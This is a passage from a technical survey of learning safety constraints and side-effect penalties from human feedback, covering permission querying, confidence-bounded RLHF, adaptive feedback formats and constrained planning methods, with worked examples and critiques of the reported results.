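PbCRL performed close to the learner that knew the true cost. Plain Bradley–Terry earned slightly more reward but exceeded the cost limit in both tasks. In Button, its average learned cost was $-0.5$, so the policy appeared safe under the learned cost, but its true cost was 11 above the limit. Testing accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because the plain model's predictions in Button were right 82% of the time, compared with 80% for PbCRL's. RLSF was far too cautious here, although Chirra and colleagues got much better results from it in a similar Goal task by labelling every step.

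The training data favoured all the methods. A program answered 20,000 queries per task without error. Of these, 18,000 concerned runs by an agent that had learned from the true cost, and a team without a cost function could not have produced such runs. Error-free answers may also exaggerate the weakness of plain Bradley–Terry, since people's occasional mistakes carry some information about size.

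Li and colleagues also tried the method on a small language model. Compared with Safe RLHF, it raised the win rate for harmlessness from 76.5% to 82.1%, as judged by another language model. The learned costs of the two models' replies were almost the same.

### Guarding against errors in the learned cost

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* argues that in long control tasks, unlike single replies, errors in the learned reward and cost accumulate from step to step. Instead of learning a cost model, the method trains a policy directly on recorded data, using comparisons for the task and safe or unsafe labels for short segments. The robot therefore doesn't have to act unsafely to learn, as it does early on with TraCeS and RLSF. But like SafeQIL, the method yields no separate cost.

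Another approach keeps the cost model and tests the trained policy before deployment. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu et al., 2025) presents one version, HC-RLHF. Like Safe RLHF, it learns a reward and a cost from separate preferences. It then trains the language model under a deliberately strict version of the cost limit, estimates the average cost on held-out data, and calculates an upper confidence bound on that average. It returns the model only if the bound is within the cost limit.

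Suppose the limit is zero and the average cost of the test replies is $-0.2$, with a standard error of 0.15. The average is below the limit, but its 95% upper bound is about $-0.2 + 1.64 \times 0.15 = 0.05$, which is above the limit, so the model fails the test. With four times as many test replies, the standard error would be about half as large, and a model with the same average would pass. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the probability of approving an unsafe model is no higher than a level the user chooses.

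This guarantee covers sampling error but not errors in the cost model. In Button, the Bradley–Terry policy had a learned cost of $-0.5$ but a true cost well over the limit, so more test runs would only have increased confidence in a false result. A user who wants a guarantee about the harm itself would need new human judgments of the test runs.

### Preferences that mix safety with other aims

All these methods ask about safety directly, but most existing collections of preferences record only which run someone liked better. The people behind them may have wanted different things. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, study whether a learner can find the safety standards that such people share. They assume that the reward of a person with goal $z$ has two parts:

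$$r(s,a,z) = r_{\text{user}}(s,a,z) + r_{\text{share}}(s,a).$$

The shared part is $-K$ for an unsafe action and 0 for any other. If $K$ is large enough, everyone prefers every safe run to every unsafe one, and Lin and Brown prove that a single reward learned from unlimited comparisons also ranks every safe run above every unsafe one. $K$ is large enough if it exceeds twice the length of a run times the largest reward or penalty a person attaches to one step. For runs of ten steps worth at most 1 each, $K$ would have to exceed 20 to meet this condition. An owner who would give up a vase to save 11 steps does not meet it.

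A learner could then add the learned reward to the reward for a new task. But the learned reward also contains the crowd's own goals. Suppose most visitors to the vase room wanted to reach the kitchen, and the robot's new task is to reach the window. It has three options, with these scores:

| Run | New task's reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| To the window, breaking the vase | 10 | 0 |
| To the window, around the vase | 6 | 2 |
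| To the kitchen | 0 | 4 |

The robot breaks the vase if the learned reward has a weight of 60%, and goes to the kitchen if the weight is 80%. It behaves correctly only when the weight is between 67% and 75%. If the visitors' enthusiasm for the kitchen raises the learned reward for going there from 4 to 6, no weight produces the right behaviour.

This gets worse when one group supplies more comparisons than the others. Lin and Brown prove that if a group's share is large enough, the learned reward ranks all runs as that group does. Suppose there are only three possible runs, to the kitchen, to the garden and into the vase, and everyone ranks the vase last. The theorem then guarantees that the learned reward matches the kitchen group's ranking once that group supplies more than two-thirds of the comparisons. In an experiment where the majority gave ten times as many preferences as the others,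 the learned reward scored safe runs above unsafe ones, but it also favoured the majority's goal.

Asking people to give reasons with their answers could help separate the safety cost from the task reward. If someone adds "it broke the vase" to a comparison, the learner can use that answer to train the cost. If they add "it got there sooner", the answer is about the task. The reason-augmented preferences of Hwang and colleagues have this form, but their method uses the reasons to improve a single reward rather than to learn a separate cost.

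When no reasons are available, Lin and Brown combine behaviours instead of rewards. Their method learns a set of skills from the crowd's preferences, where each skill is a policy that suits one kind of user. Since all the users avoid unsafe actions, each skill should avoid them too. The method then freezes the skills and trains a second policy to choose which skill to use at each stage. The only reward used in this training is the new task's, but a further term keeps the policy close to the skills that were common in the data, because an unusual skill might be unsafe.

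In six simulated environments, Lin and Brown report a safety cost about 97% lower than that of an agent trained on the task reward alone, and a reward comparable to that of an agent trained with the true safety signal. The method also worked better with unbalanced crowds than adding the rewards did. Its skills still limit what it can do. If no visitor ever wanted to go near the window, the robot may have no skill that takes it there. Switching skills can also leave the robot in a state that is rare for the new skill, where its caution is least reliable.

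## Choosing what to ask, where and in which form

People will answer only a limited number of questions, so a robot has to choose them well. RLSF chooses which runs to show a person by how new the runs' states are, but a new run can be irrelevant to what the robot does next. A planner can be more selective because it can work out in advance which answers would change its plan.

### Asking for permission

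The permission-seeking robot from the early planning work divides the features of its surroundings into three groups, which Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, call free, locked and unknown. The robot may change free features, such as its own position, and must never change locked ones. It treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise. Its best safe plan is then the solution of a linear program. If $x(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$, the program is

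$$\max_x \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x(s,a) = 0$$

in every state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value. Further equations keep the visits consistent with the transition probabilities.

Suppose the robot has to take a letter to the study in as few steps as possible. The shortest route takes 6 steps, but the robot has to open a closed door and dirty a clean rug. A second route takes 8 steps, and the robot has to open the same door and push a box aside. The door, the rug and the box are the unknown features. A third route changes none of them but takes 12 steps. Without asking, the robot takes the third route, which is safe but may seem silly to its owner.

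The algorithm first finds which features are worth asking about. It plans as if it were allowed to change everything, finds the 6-step route, and lists the door and the rug. If the door is off limits, the best plan is the 12-step route, which adds nothing to the list. If the rug is off limits, the best plan is the 8-step route, which adds the box. If both the rug and the box are off limits, the best plan is the 12-step route again. The algorithm can skip the other four combinations because it already knows their best plans. For instance, if only the box is off limits, the 6-step route is still available. A lamp in the corner that none of these plans would move never gets onto the list, so the robot never asks about it. Zhang and colleagues prove that this procedure finds every plan that could be best under some set of permissions.

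Now suppose the robot may ask one question, about two features. Let $u(q,c)$ be the return of its best safe plan after it asks about the features in $q$, if $c$ is the set of features the owner would let it change. The maximum regret of a question is

$$MR(q) = \max_{q',\,c}\,\big[u(q',c) - u(q,c)\big],$$

where $q'$ is any other question of the same size. This is the most that the robot could lose by having asked $q$ instead of something better. The robot picks the question with the smallest maximum regret.

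| Question | Regret if only the door and rug may change | Regret if only the door and box may change | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door and rug | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Door and box | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Rug and box | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The robot therefore asks about the door and the rug. If the owner allows the door but protects the rug, the robot has to take 12 steps when it might have taken 8, so its regret is 4. Asking about the rug and the box is no better than asking nothing, since both of the shorter routes also need the door.

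This criterion doesn't require an estimate of what the owner will say, but it can't use one if it's available. Suppose the owner is certain to allow the door, 5% likely to allow the rug and 95% likely to allow the box. The question the robot chooses by this criterion saves 0.3 steps on average, while asking about the door and the box would save 3.8.

With many features there are too many questions to compare. The search in the 2018 paper starts from one question, finds the permissions under which that question would leave the robot with the highest regret, and adds the features involved to a pool. It considers only questions drawn from this pool and skips any it can prove is no better than one already evaluated. In one example, with a chain of carpets, it finds the best pair to ask about after looking at three of them, however long the chain is. A greedy alternative, which keeps adding features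 from the most valuable plans, can choose badly. In another example, with three carpets, the greedy method asks about the two on the best route, while the minimax-regret question covers one of those two and the third carpet.

Zhang and colleagues tested the search on 1,500 randomly generated 6-by-6 grids with ten carpets each. It always found a minimax-regret question, and for longer questions it took far less time than checking every possible one. The greedy method did nearly as well for short questions but worse for medium-length ones. When the robot could ask about almost everything, the choice of method hardly mattered.

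The approach also extends to conditional permissions, such as letting the robot open a door as long as it closes it again. In one such case, the greedy method asked only whether the robot could open the door and whether it had to close it afterwards. The minimax method asked about the door and the carpet, because closing a door takes only one step and the carpet mattered more.

An approximate search may produce a poor question, but it doesn't make the robot less safe, because the robot still changes only the features it has permission to change. Safety still depends on a complete list of features and a correct model of how actions affect them.

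### When the robot has no safe plan

Suppose somebody blocks the 12-step route. The robot no longer has a plan it knows to be safe, and the minimax-regret method can't start without one. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) addresses this case. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it either has permission for a whole route or knows that no permissible route exists. It aims to ask the fewest questions on average, so it needs a probability that the owner will allow each change.

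Let that probability be 0.5 for the door and 0.6 each for the rug and the box. An obvious approach is to take the route most likely to be safe and ask about its most promising feature, which here means starting with the rug. This takes 2.24 questions on average. The best strategy starts with the door, even though the owner is less likely to allow it. Half the time the answer is no, and the robot can stop at once because both routes need the door. If the answer is yes, the robot asks about the rug, and about the box only if the owner protects the rug. The average is

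$$1 + 0.5\,(1 + 0.4 \times 1) = 1.7 \text{ questions}.$$

To find such questions without checking every possible strategy, the algorithm keeps two collections of sets. The first contains the features that each route would change:

$$\{\text{door}, \text{rug}\}, \quad \{\text{door}, \text{box}\}.$$

No safe plan exists once every one of these sets contains a forbidden feature. The second collection contains the smallest sets of features that would block every route if the owner forbade all of them:

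$$\{\text{door}\}, \quad \{\text{rug}, \text{box}\}.$$

A safe plan exists once every one of these contains a permitted feature. Each answer therefore makes progress towards one of two proofs, and the robot scores a question by the progress it expects towards both:

$$h(\phi) = p(\phi)\,\frac{B_\phi}{B} + \big(1-p(\phi)\big)\frac{R_\phi}{R}.$$

Here $p(\phi)$ is the probability that the owner allows a change to feature $\phi$, $B$ is the number of blocking sets that still lack a permitted feature, and $B_\phi$ is the number of those sets that contain $\phi$. The corresponding counts for route sets are $R$ and $R_\phi$. The door scores $0.5 \times \tfrac12 + 0.5 \times \tfrac22 = 0.75$. The rug and the box each score $0.6 \times \tfrac12 + 0.4 \times \tfrac12 = 0.5$, so the robot asks about the door.

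This score can mislead when one outcome is much more likely than the other. Suppose the owner allows the door with probability 0.9, but the rug and the box with only 0.1 each. The door still scores highest, at 0.55 against 0.5, and starting there takes 2.71 questions on average. But the chance that any safe plan exists is only 17%, so the robot would do better to try to prove that there isn't one. Asking about the rug and then the box takes 2.09 questions on average. A second, slower rule finds this order by estimating how many questions would remain after each possible answer, given how likely a safe plan is.

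In simulated grids with 10 to 14 carpets, both rules came close to the smallest possible average number of questions. Finding the exact optimum took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets, far longer than either rule needed. Simpler rules were competitive only when the owner was likely to allow nearly everything or nearly nothing. The slower rule was also the closest to the minimum in a 10-by-10 grid with 40 carpets, where Zhang and colleagues gave the algorithm five seconds to build its two collections and then used whatever it had found. The experiments drew each carpet's answer independently from probabilities that the robot knew. A real owner who protects one carpet probably protects others, and a robot that ignored this would ask too many questions.

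### Yes-or-no labels with a guarantee

Permission questions need features that the robot and its owner both understand, such as "the rug". A robot that relies on a camera may have no list of such features. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) instead lets the robot ask whether one action in one state is safe. The robot must never take an unsafe action, even during training, and it can ask only between episodes and only about states it has already visited.

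A yes-or-no answer is hard to generalise from. Suppose a corridor ends in a staircase, and the robot knows only that the cells are safe up to some point and unsafe after it. If the owner says the second cell is safe, the third is still in doubt. The robot could predict where the danger begins from numerical safety scores that fell steadily along the corridor, but not from a series of yeses.

Their algorithm, SABRE, begins with a set of candidate safety rules and one policy known to be safe, such as standing still:

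1. The robot discards every rule that contradicts an answer. It allows itself the known safe policy and any other policy that all the remaining rules call safe.
2. Among these, it trains a policy to reach states where the remaining rules disagree about some action. The task reward plays no part yet.
3. It runs this policy for a batch of episodes. A person then labels the disputed actions in the states it visited.
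4. After several rounds of steps 2 and 3, the robot returns to step 1 with more labels and a larger set of allowed policies.
5. After as many of these larger cycles as an episode has steps, it trains on the task reward, using only allowed policies.

In the corridor, each cycle lets the robot go one cell further, so the number of cycles matches the length of an episode. A robot that pursued the task reward from the start, and asked only when it happened to reach a doubtful state, might take a long time to learn about states it needs for the best policy.

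Bennett and colleagues prove that, with certainty, SABRE takes no unsafe action in training and returns a safe policy. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy's return is also within $\epsilon$ of the best that any safe policy could achieve. For episodes of $H$ steps, the bound on the number of labels grows as $H^2\log(1/\epsilon)$, ignoring some other factors, while the bound on the number of episodes grows at least as fast as $H^4/\epsilon$. Halving $\epsilon$ therefore at least doubles the bound on episodes but adds only a fixed amount to the bound on labels.

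The safety guarantee holds only if the true rule is among the candidates, the starting policy is safe, every label is correct, and the reinforcement learning algorithm stays within the allowed policies while it trains. For example, if the owner overlooks an electrical cord and approves an action that runs over it, the robot discards the true rule and the guarantee no longer holds.

The guarantees about return and labels need three more assumptions. The reinforcement learning algorithm must be able to come close to the best policy for any reward. A limited number of policies must cover the states that safe behaviour can reach, and the disputed region must shrink fast enough as the remaining rules approach the true one. Bennett and colleagues regard the requirement that the set of candidates contain the true rule as a major limitation. A neural network that approximates the rule may not meet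 this requirement.

SABRE was tested in a small simulated task with four actions and five steps per episode. The robot could learn little about safety from the highest-reward path but could learn about it quickly from a low-reward one. SABRE took the low-reward path first, then learned a nearly optimal policy, all within 7,000 episodes. It took no unsafe actions and asked for labels on about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. The candidate safety rules included the true one by design, so the experiment confirms the theory but doesn't test what happens when the true rule is missing.

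### Choosing the format as well

SABRE always asks for the same kind of answer. Anand and Saisubramanian let the robot choose between approval, correction, ranking and the other formats described earlier. Their method, adaptive feedback selection, appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in a longer published version in February 2026. It assumes that the robot knows how likely the person is to answer in each format and how much effort each takes. It also assumes that every answer is correct. The robot repeats the following steps:

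1. It groups states with similar features into clusters. In the vase task, one cluster holds the cells with a vase on a carpet, another those with a vase on a hard floor, and a third the empty cells.
2. It draws a batch of states to ask about. Every cluster contributes at least one, and clusters with higher weights contribute more. All the weights are equal at first.
3. It chooses one format and uses it for the whole batch.
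4. If the person answers, it turns the answers into labels of no harm, mild harm or severe harm and retrains a classifier on all the labels so far.
5. It raises the weight of the clusters where the previous classifier was most wrong, and updates its score for the format it used.
6. It stops when it has spent its budget, or when the classifier's predictions are close enough to the labels.

Steps 5 and 6 measure error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions over the three labels. In the paper's example, a state has four actions, and the person rejects the first. The labels then show three harmless actions and one severe one, which gives $\hat p = (0.75, 0, 0.25)$ for no, mild and severe harm. The retrained classifier correctly predicts severe harm for the first action, but also predicts mild harm for the third, so $\hat q = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25)$. The divergence is

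$$\sum_l \hat p(l)\ln\frac{\hat p(l)}{\hat q(l)} = 0.75\ln\frac{0.75}{0.5} + 0.25\ln\frac{0.25}{0.25} \approx 0.304.$$

The cluster weights use the previous classifier instead, which had predicted that all four actions were harmless. It gave severe harm a probability of zero, so the divergence is infinite. A program has to replace the zero with a small number, and the cluster weights then depend on the number chosen. With 0.01 the divergence is about 0.60, and with 0.0001 it is about 1.74.

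Another weakness of the measure is that it counts how many actions have each label but ignores which ones. Suppose the person says that only going forward breaks the vase, and the classifier predicts that only going left does. Both distributions are $(0.75, 0, 0.25)$, so the divergence is zero. The robot would treat that state as fully learned and drive forward into the vase.

### What the format rule favours

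To choose the format, the robot maximises

$$\frac{\psi(f)}{V_f\,C(f)} + \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_f + \epsilon}},$$

where $\psi(f)$ is the probability that the person answers in format $f$, $C(f)$ is the effort it takes, $t$ counts the rounds and $n_f$ counts the answers received in that format. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The square root favours formats the robot has rarely used. $V_f$ is the average divergence between the labels and the retrained classifier's predictions when the robot last received an answer in that format.

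The divergence $V_f$ is in the denominator of the rule in both the preprint and the published version, so the rule gives a higher score to the format with the smaller divergence when the chance of an answer and the effort are equal. For example, if two formats each have an 80% chance of an answer and an effort of 2, the one with $V_f = 0.3$ contributes 1.3 to the score and the one with $V_f = 0.1$ contributes 4. This conflicts with Anand and Saisubramanian's description, which calls $V_f$ the information gain of a format and says that the rule selects the most informative one.

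This makes some sense if we read $V_f$ as the error left over after training. The rule then favours formats that take the person little effort, that they are likely to answer, and whose labels the classifier can reproduce. However, the leftover error can also be small because the robot learned nothing from the format. Suppose the robot asks for approval of actions it already predicts are harmless, and the person approves them all. The labels match the predictions, so $V_f$ is close to zero and the score for approval becomes very large. Every format also starts with $V_f = 0$, so the formula as printed is undefined for a format until the robot has tried it. The experiments therefore test a method that adapts its formats, but they aren't evidence that it picks the most informative ones.

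### Simulations

The published version simulates three tasks, with a program giving the feedback: a vehicle crosses grass and puddles, a robot crosses a room full of vases, and a robot pushes a box over hazards and can avoid harm by wrapping the box first. Adaptive selection reduced the penalty for side effects at least as much as the alternatives did. The alternatives included choosing the lowest-cost format, choosing the format the person was most likely to answer, and Ghosal and colleagues' reward inference, which chooses formats by information gain given the person's estimated reliability. Stopping when the divergence became small reduced the number of queries and gave comparable penalties.

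The robot had to take longer routes to achieve this. The table gives the average cost of completing the task, which is mostly the number of steps. The last two columns give the adaptive method's result in each version of the paper.

| Task | No learning | Reward inference | True penalties known | Adaptive, preprint | Adaptive, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass and puddles | 36.1 | 40.1 | 51.4 | 49.2 | 64.8 |
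| Vases | 36.0 | 37.4 | 54.5 | 63.0 | 52.7 |
| Box pushing | 39.8 | 42.2 | 44.6 | 46.2 | 48.3 |

In the published results, the vehicle's route was 79% longer than without learning, although Anand and Saisubramanian describe the effect on the task as not substantial. Much of the extra length came from avoiding damage, since even a planner that knew the true penalties took a 42% longer route. The adaptive vehicle still needed 26% more steps than that planner, which suggests that it was also avoiding harmless places. In the preprint, the unnecessary detours were in the vase task instead. Only the column of adaptive results changed between the two versions.

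The preprint also compares single formats with pairs. The pairs that helped most included corrections, the best single format. Approval and ranking each improved considerably when the robot combined them with corrections, whereas a robot that combined approval with and without severity grades still needed many queries. The best order varied between tasks, with demo-action mismatch more useful before corrections in box pushing and after them in the vase task. Anand and Saisubramanian argue that a designer can rarely know the right order in advance, so the robot should choose as it learns. That is reasonable, but the baselines for the adaptive method don't include the more obvious alternative, a robot that always asks for corrections.

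These learning problems were also small. The designers gave the classifier only the features that determine the harm, such as whether a cell has a vase and a carpet, so in the vase task it had to distinguish only three kinds of cell. A home robot would have to learn which of many features matter.

The preprint includes one test with recordings of real people playing the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The robot could learn from their demonstrations and from where they looked. It completed the crossing at an average cost of about 1,700, compared with 62,000 for a robot that learned nothing about the cars. Being hit sends the chicken back, so avoiding harm also saves time in this game.

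### Thirty people and a robot arm

For the published version, the researchers recruited 30 people aged 18 to 72 to teach a real robot arm to deliver a plush toy and a rigid box to their bins without hitting the objects on the table. Hitting a fragile object counted as mild harm with the toy and severe harm with the box. The participants first practised four formats and rated how likely they would be to answer in each and how much effort it took. The robot used these ratings as its $\psi$ and $C$.

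Each person then taught the robot in four conditions, in varying order. One used the full adaptive method. Another chose the formats adaptively but drew the states at random. A third chose the states adaptively but always asked for a demonstration and compared it with the robot's own action. The fourth used reward inference. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Condition | Penalty for side effects | Workload, 1 to 7 | Competence, 1 to 9 |
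|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 3.83 (1.21) | 2.34 (0.12) | 7.04 (0.32) |
| Reward inference | 5.00 (0.00) | 2.64 (0.19) | 6.68 (0.32) |
| Adaptive, demonstrations only | 10.50 (0.37) | 2.56 (0.19) | 5.88 (0.30) |
| Adaptive, random states | 11.55 (1.57) | 2.26 (0.15) | 5.88 (0.32) |

The full method had a much lower penalty than either partial version, so choosing the states and choosing the formats both seem to matter. But demonstrations were the only fixed format in the study, and corrections had worked better in the simulations.

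The evidence that the method beats reward inference is weak. The difference of 1.17 is about one standard error, and if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in three. The paper reports no significance test for the penalties. The standard errors also show that the robots trained by reward inference all incurred a penalty of 5, while the adaptive results varied widely. With 30 people, a standard error of 1.21 means a standard deviation of about 6.6, so with an average of 3.83, some of the adaptive robots must have done worse than 5. An owner might prefer reward inference because its result is more predictable.

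The study measured workload on a seven-point scale and compared the formats and the conditions separately. Approval was the easiest format, with an average of 2.11, and demonstrating an action was the hardest, at 2.62. This was the only significant difference between formats ($p = 0.026$). Among the conditions, the only significant difference was that adaptive formats with random states took less effort than reward inference ($p = 0.033$). The full adaptive method also had a lower average workload than reward inference, but not significantly. All the averages were below 3, so none of the conditions was much of a burden for an hour.

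People rated the adaptive robot as significantly more competent than the robots from the two partial versions, but not significantly more competent than the one trained by reward inference. They rated its questions below the midpoint of 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, with an average of 3.14 for how well the states it asked about matched the ones they thought important and 3.79 for how well the formats matched their preferences. Neither rating differed significantly between the conditions.

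## Turning a learned constraint into behaviour with fewer side effects

The robot uses people's answers to estimate how bad each action is, but it must still decide how much of its task to give up to avoid the bad ones. Planners differ in how they make this trade-off, so the same learned penalty can lead to different behaviour.

### Four uses of one penalty

Suppose the robot has learned that breaking the vase carries a penalty of 10. The straight line takes 6 steps and the detour takes 10.

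A weighted sum multiplies the penalty by a weight $w$ and subtracts it from the task reward. The straight line is then worth $-6 - 10w$ and the detour $-10$, so the robot takes the detour once $w$ exceeds 0.4.

When the objectives are ranked, the task comes first. The robot considers only plans whose task reward is within a set amount, the slack, of the best, and picks the one with the lowest penalty. It takes the detour once the slack reaches 4, whether the penalty is 5 or 50.

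A limit caps the average harm, as in a constrained MDP. If the owner allows an average of 0.25 broken vases per run, the best policy takes the 6-step straight line, which breaks one vase, in one run out of four and the 10-step route in the others. The mean length is $0.25 \times 6 + 0.75 \times 10 = 9$ steps.

Blocking, used by the permission-seeking robot and the Blocker for Atari games, removes the harmful action altogether. The robot then always takes the detour, however long it is.

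| Use | What the user sets | Ordinary vase room | Vase in the only passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A weight | Detour if the weight exceeds 0.4 | Crosses if arriving is worth more than the weighted penalty |
| Ranking with slack | The acceptable loss | Detour if the slack is at least 4 | Crosses and breaks the vase |
| Limit on average harm | Broken vases per run | At 0.25, breaks the vase in one run in four | Crosses in at most one run in four |
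| Blocked action | The forbidden actions | Always takes the detour | No solution |

A weighted sum is right when the owner can express the harm in the same unit as the task. That is often difficult, since delay is measured in minutes and a dirty rug in cleaning bills. A ranking avoids the conversion, because the owner only has to say how long they are willing to wait. However, it limits the delay to the task and not the amount of harm, so Saisubramanian and colleagues advise against it when the harm is safety-critical.

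Limiting the total harm suits mild effects that recur over many runs, such as bumpy rides in a fleet of cars. It makes little sense for harm that can happen only once, such as breaking an owner's only vase. Blocking unsafe states is right for severe or irreversible harm if the labels are reliable. A single safe state wrongly labelled unsafe in a narrow passage can make the task impossible.

### Finding the smallest sufficient slack

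Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, applied the ranking with slack to side effects that people discover only after deployment. In the longer journal version of 2022, Saisubramanian and colleagues calculate how much slack the robot needs:

1. The robot plans for the task alone and records the expected return of its best plan.
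2. It disables every action that has a side effect, in the states where it has one.
3. It plans again with the actions that remain.
4. The difference between the two returns is the slack. If no plan remains, the slack is infinite.

For the vase room, this gives the slack of 4. The paper proves that the result is the smallest slack that avoids every side effect, if the robot knows all the side effects and solves both planning problems exactly. A robot that hasn't learned about the vase gets a slack of 0 and breaks the vase. If the detour has false labels, the slack is too large or infinite.

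In one of the paper's examples, a slack of 25% of the task's value leaves a penalty of 3, and eliminating the penalty requires a slack of 50%. The planner uses all the slack it has, however small the benefit, so the user has to decide whether removing the last 3 units of penalty justifies the extra slack.

The main test was again the puddle world, where a fast move counts 1 against the vehicle, a slow move 2 and a splash 5, or 10 near a pedestrian. The researchers used five layouts of a 15-by-15 grid and averaged the results over 100 trials of planning and driving. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, learned the penalty from the vehicle's speed, whether there was a puddle and whether a pedestrian was nearby.

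Suppose a route has 30 fast moves, 4 of them through puddles, and a pedestrian is beside one puddle. The penalty is 10 for that puddle and 5 for each of the other three, which makes 25 in total. Slowing down for every puddle raises the cost from 30 to 34, so the slack is 4, or 13%. In the experiments, the calculated slack was typically no more than 15% of the task's cost. With a slack of only 2, the vehicle does best by slowing down for the pedestrian and one other puddle, which leaves a penalty of 10. In the experiments, the penalty also tended to fall as the slack rose from 40% to 100% of the calculated value, while the cost of the task changed little.

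Approval feedback on randomly chosen actions greatly reduced the penalty after 500 queries, and corrections did so with fewer queries. Performance suffered when the researchers removed every feature except speed. A vehicle with that model can't distinguish a fast move through a puddle from a fast move on a dry road, so no amount of feedback can teach it to slow down only for puddles.

A weighted sum with a weight of 0.8 did poorly with a penalty learned from feedback, however many queries the robot made. With a perfect model of the side effects, though, it sometimes did as well as a planner with complete information. This suggests that weighted sums can be sensitive to errors in the learned penalty.

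The ranking has a weakness of its own, which comes from how the planner spends the slack. Instead of checking the total loss, it gives each state a small allowance. With slack $\delta$ and discount factor $\gamma$, an action may lose at most

$$\eta = (1-\gamma)\,\delta$$

compared with the best action in that state. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the allowance is 5% of the slack. If a single turn commits the robot to the detour, that turn uses up all the slack at once, so the planner forbids it. The robot then breaks the vase even though the detour is within the slack.

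Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues demonstrated this problem in 2023 in *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*. Their robot could avoid dirtying a rug by wrapping a box first, at a loss of 5, which was exactly its slack. The ranked planner never wrapped the box, even with a perfect model of the side effects, but a planner that limited only the total loss did. On a larger driving grid, the ranked planner caused a side effect in every run, even with a slack of 25%.

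Two differences between the studies may explain why this seems to contradict the puddle-world results. Srivastava and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.99$, which makes each state's allowance five times smaller. They also measured the share of runs with any side effect, so a run with one splash instead of five did not count as an improvement.

### Training under a limit

In a small grid, a linear program can find the best policy under a limit. For a policy represented by a neural network, researchers often use Lagrangian training, which turns the limit into a weighted sum and adjusts the weight $\lambda$ as training proceeds:

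$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_\pi\ J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

The learner improves the policy for the current $\lambda$, measures the average cost, and then updates

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is now a step size. Harm becomes more expensive while the policy exceeds the limit and cheaper while it is below it.

In the vase room, suppose a broken vase has a cost of 1, with $d = 0.25$ and $\eta = 1$. The straight line is worth $-6 - \lambda$, so the robot prefers it until $\lambda$ reaches 4. Each round with a broken vase adds 0.75 to $\lambda$, which rises from 0 to 4.5 in six rounds. The robot then switches to the detour, and each round without damage subtracts 0.25. After three such rounds $\lambda$ is below 4 again, and the robot returns to the straight line.

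Over many rounds, the robot breaks the vase in one round out of four, exactly as the limit allows. But each policy breaks the vase either always or never, so no single policy meets the limit and uses it fully. A developer who stops training at the wrong moment gets a robot that always breaks the vase. A robot that picks one of the saved policies at random before each run would break it in one run out of four on average.

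Neural networks change more gradually and can learn to randomise, but their costs can still oscillate around the limit. While the cost is too high, $\lambda$ keeps growing, so it is still large when the cost reaches the limit. The policy then becomes more cautious than necessary, $\lambda$ falls, and the cost rises again. Smaller steps reduce the swings but slow training. In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel instead made $\lambda$ respond to the size of the current violation and to how fast the cost was changing, as engineers do to steady a thermostat.

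*Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories* (Low, Kumar and Sanner, 2023) used Lagrangian training to limit the share of runs with each category of harm, such as mild or severe. People label whole runs, and a recurrent neural network learns to predict the category. The simplest training method makes every action in a harmful run less likely, even if only a few caused the harm. Low and colleagues had a model of the environment, so they could calculate how a change in the policy would affect the network's prediction, and this worked significantly better than the simplest method.

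### Penalties nobody thought to specify

A planner can only avoid the harms in its penalty function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues addressed the missing ones in 2017 with inverse reward design. Their robot treats the reward its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wanted. The designer had certain environments in mind and chose a reward $\tilde r$ that worked well there, so the robot infers the true reward $r$ from

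$$P(r \mid \tilde r) \propto P(\tilde r \mid r, \text{design environment})\,P(r).$$

Suppose the designer tested the robot in rooms without vases and gave it a reward of $-1$ per step. That reward works equally well in those rooms whether or not breaking a vase matters. So when the robot first encounters a vase, it cannot infer the penalty for breaking one from that reward.

If the penalty is 0, 1 or 10 with equal probability, its average is 3.7. A robot that plans for the average goes straight, because the expected value is $-9.7$, compared with $-10$ for the detour. A cautious planner compares the worst cases, which are $-16$ for the straight line and $-10$ for the detour, so it takes the detour.

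The same rule makes the robot walk round a new doormat, because it has no evidence about doormats either. A single answer from a person can end that caution. Saisubramanian and colleagues add that the inference doesn't scale to large, complex settings, and that the approach assumes the robot knows its reward might be wrong.

Cautious planning can also use a penalty learned from people. If several candidate penalties fit their answers, the robot can score each plan by its worst result under any of those penalties, then choose the plan with the best score.

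### Harm that depends on the whole run

A penalty for each state and action can't express every harm. An owner may not mind one muddy footprint on the carpet but may object to a trail of them. The third footprint is then worse than the first, even though the robot takes the same action in the same kind of cell.

Srivastava and colleagues give the robot a small memory for this, called a finite state controller. It has a few nodes, and each step of a run can move it from one node to another. For the muddy robot, the nodes could stand for no footprints, one, two, and three or more. At the end of the run, the controller predicts whether the harm was absent, mild or severe. The training data contains only labelled runs, not the nodes, so the learner alternates between estimating which nodes each run passed through and adjusting the transitions to fit those estimates.

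The planner then combines the robot's state and the controller's node into one larger state. In this larger model, harm depends only on the current combined state and the next step, so a linear program can find the best policy. The program limits how often each kind of harm occurs and the total loss on the task.

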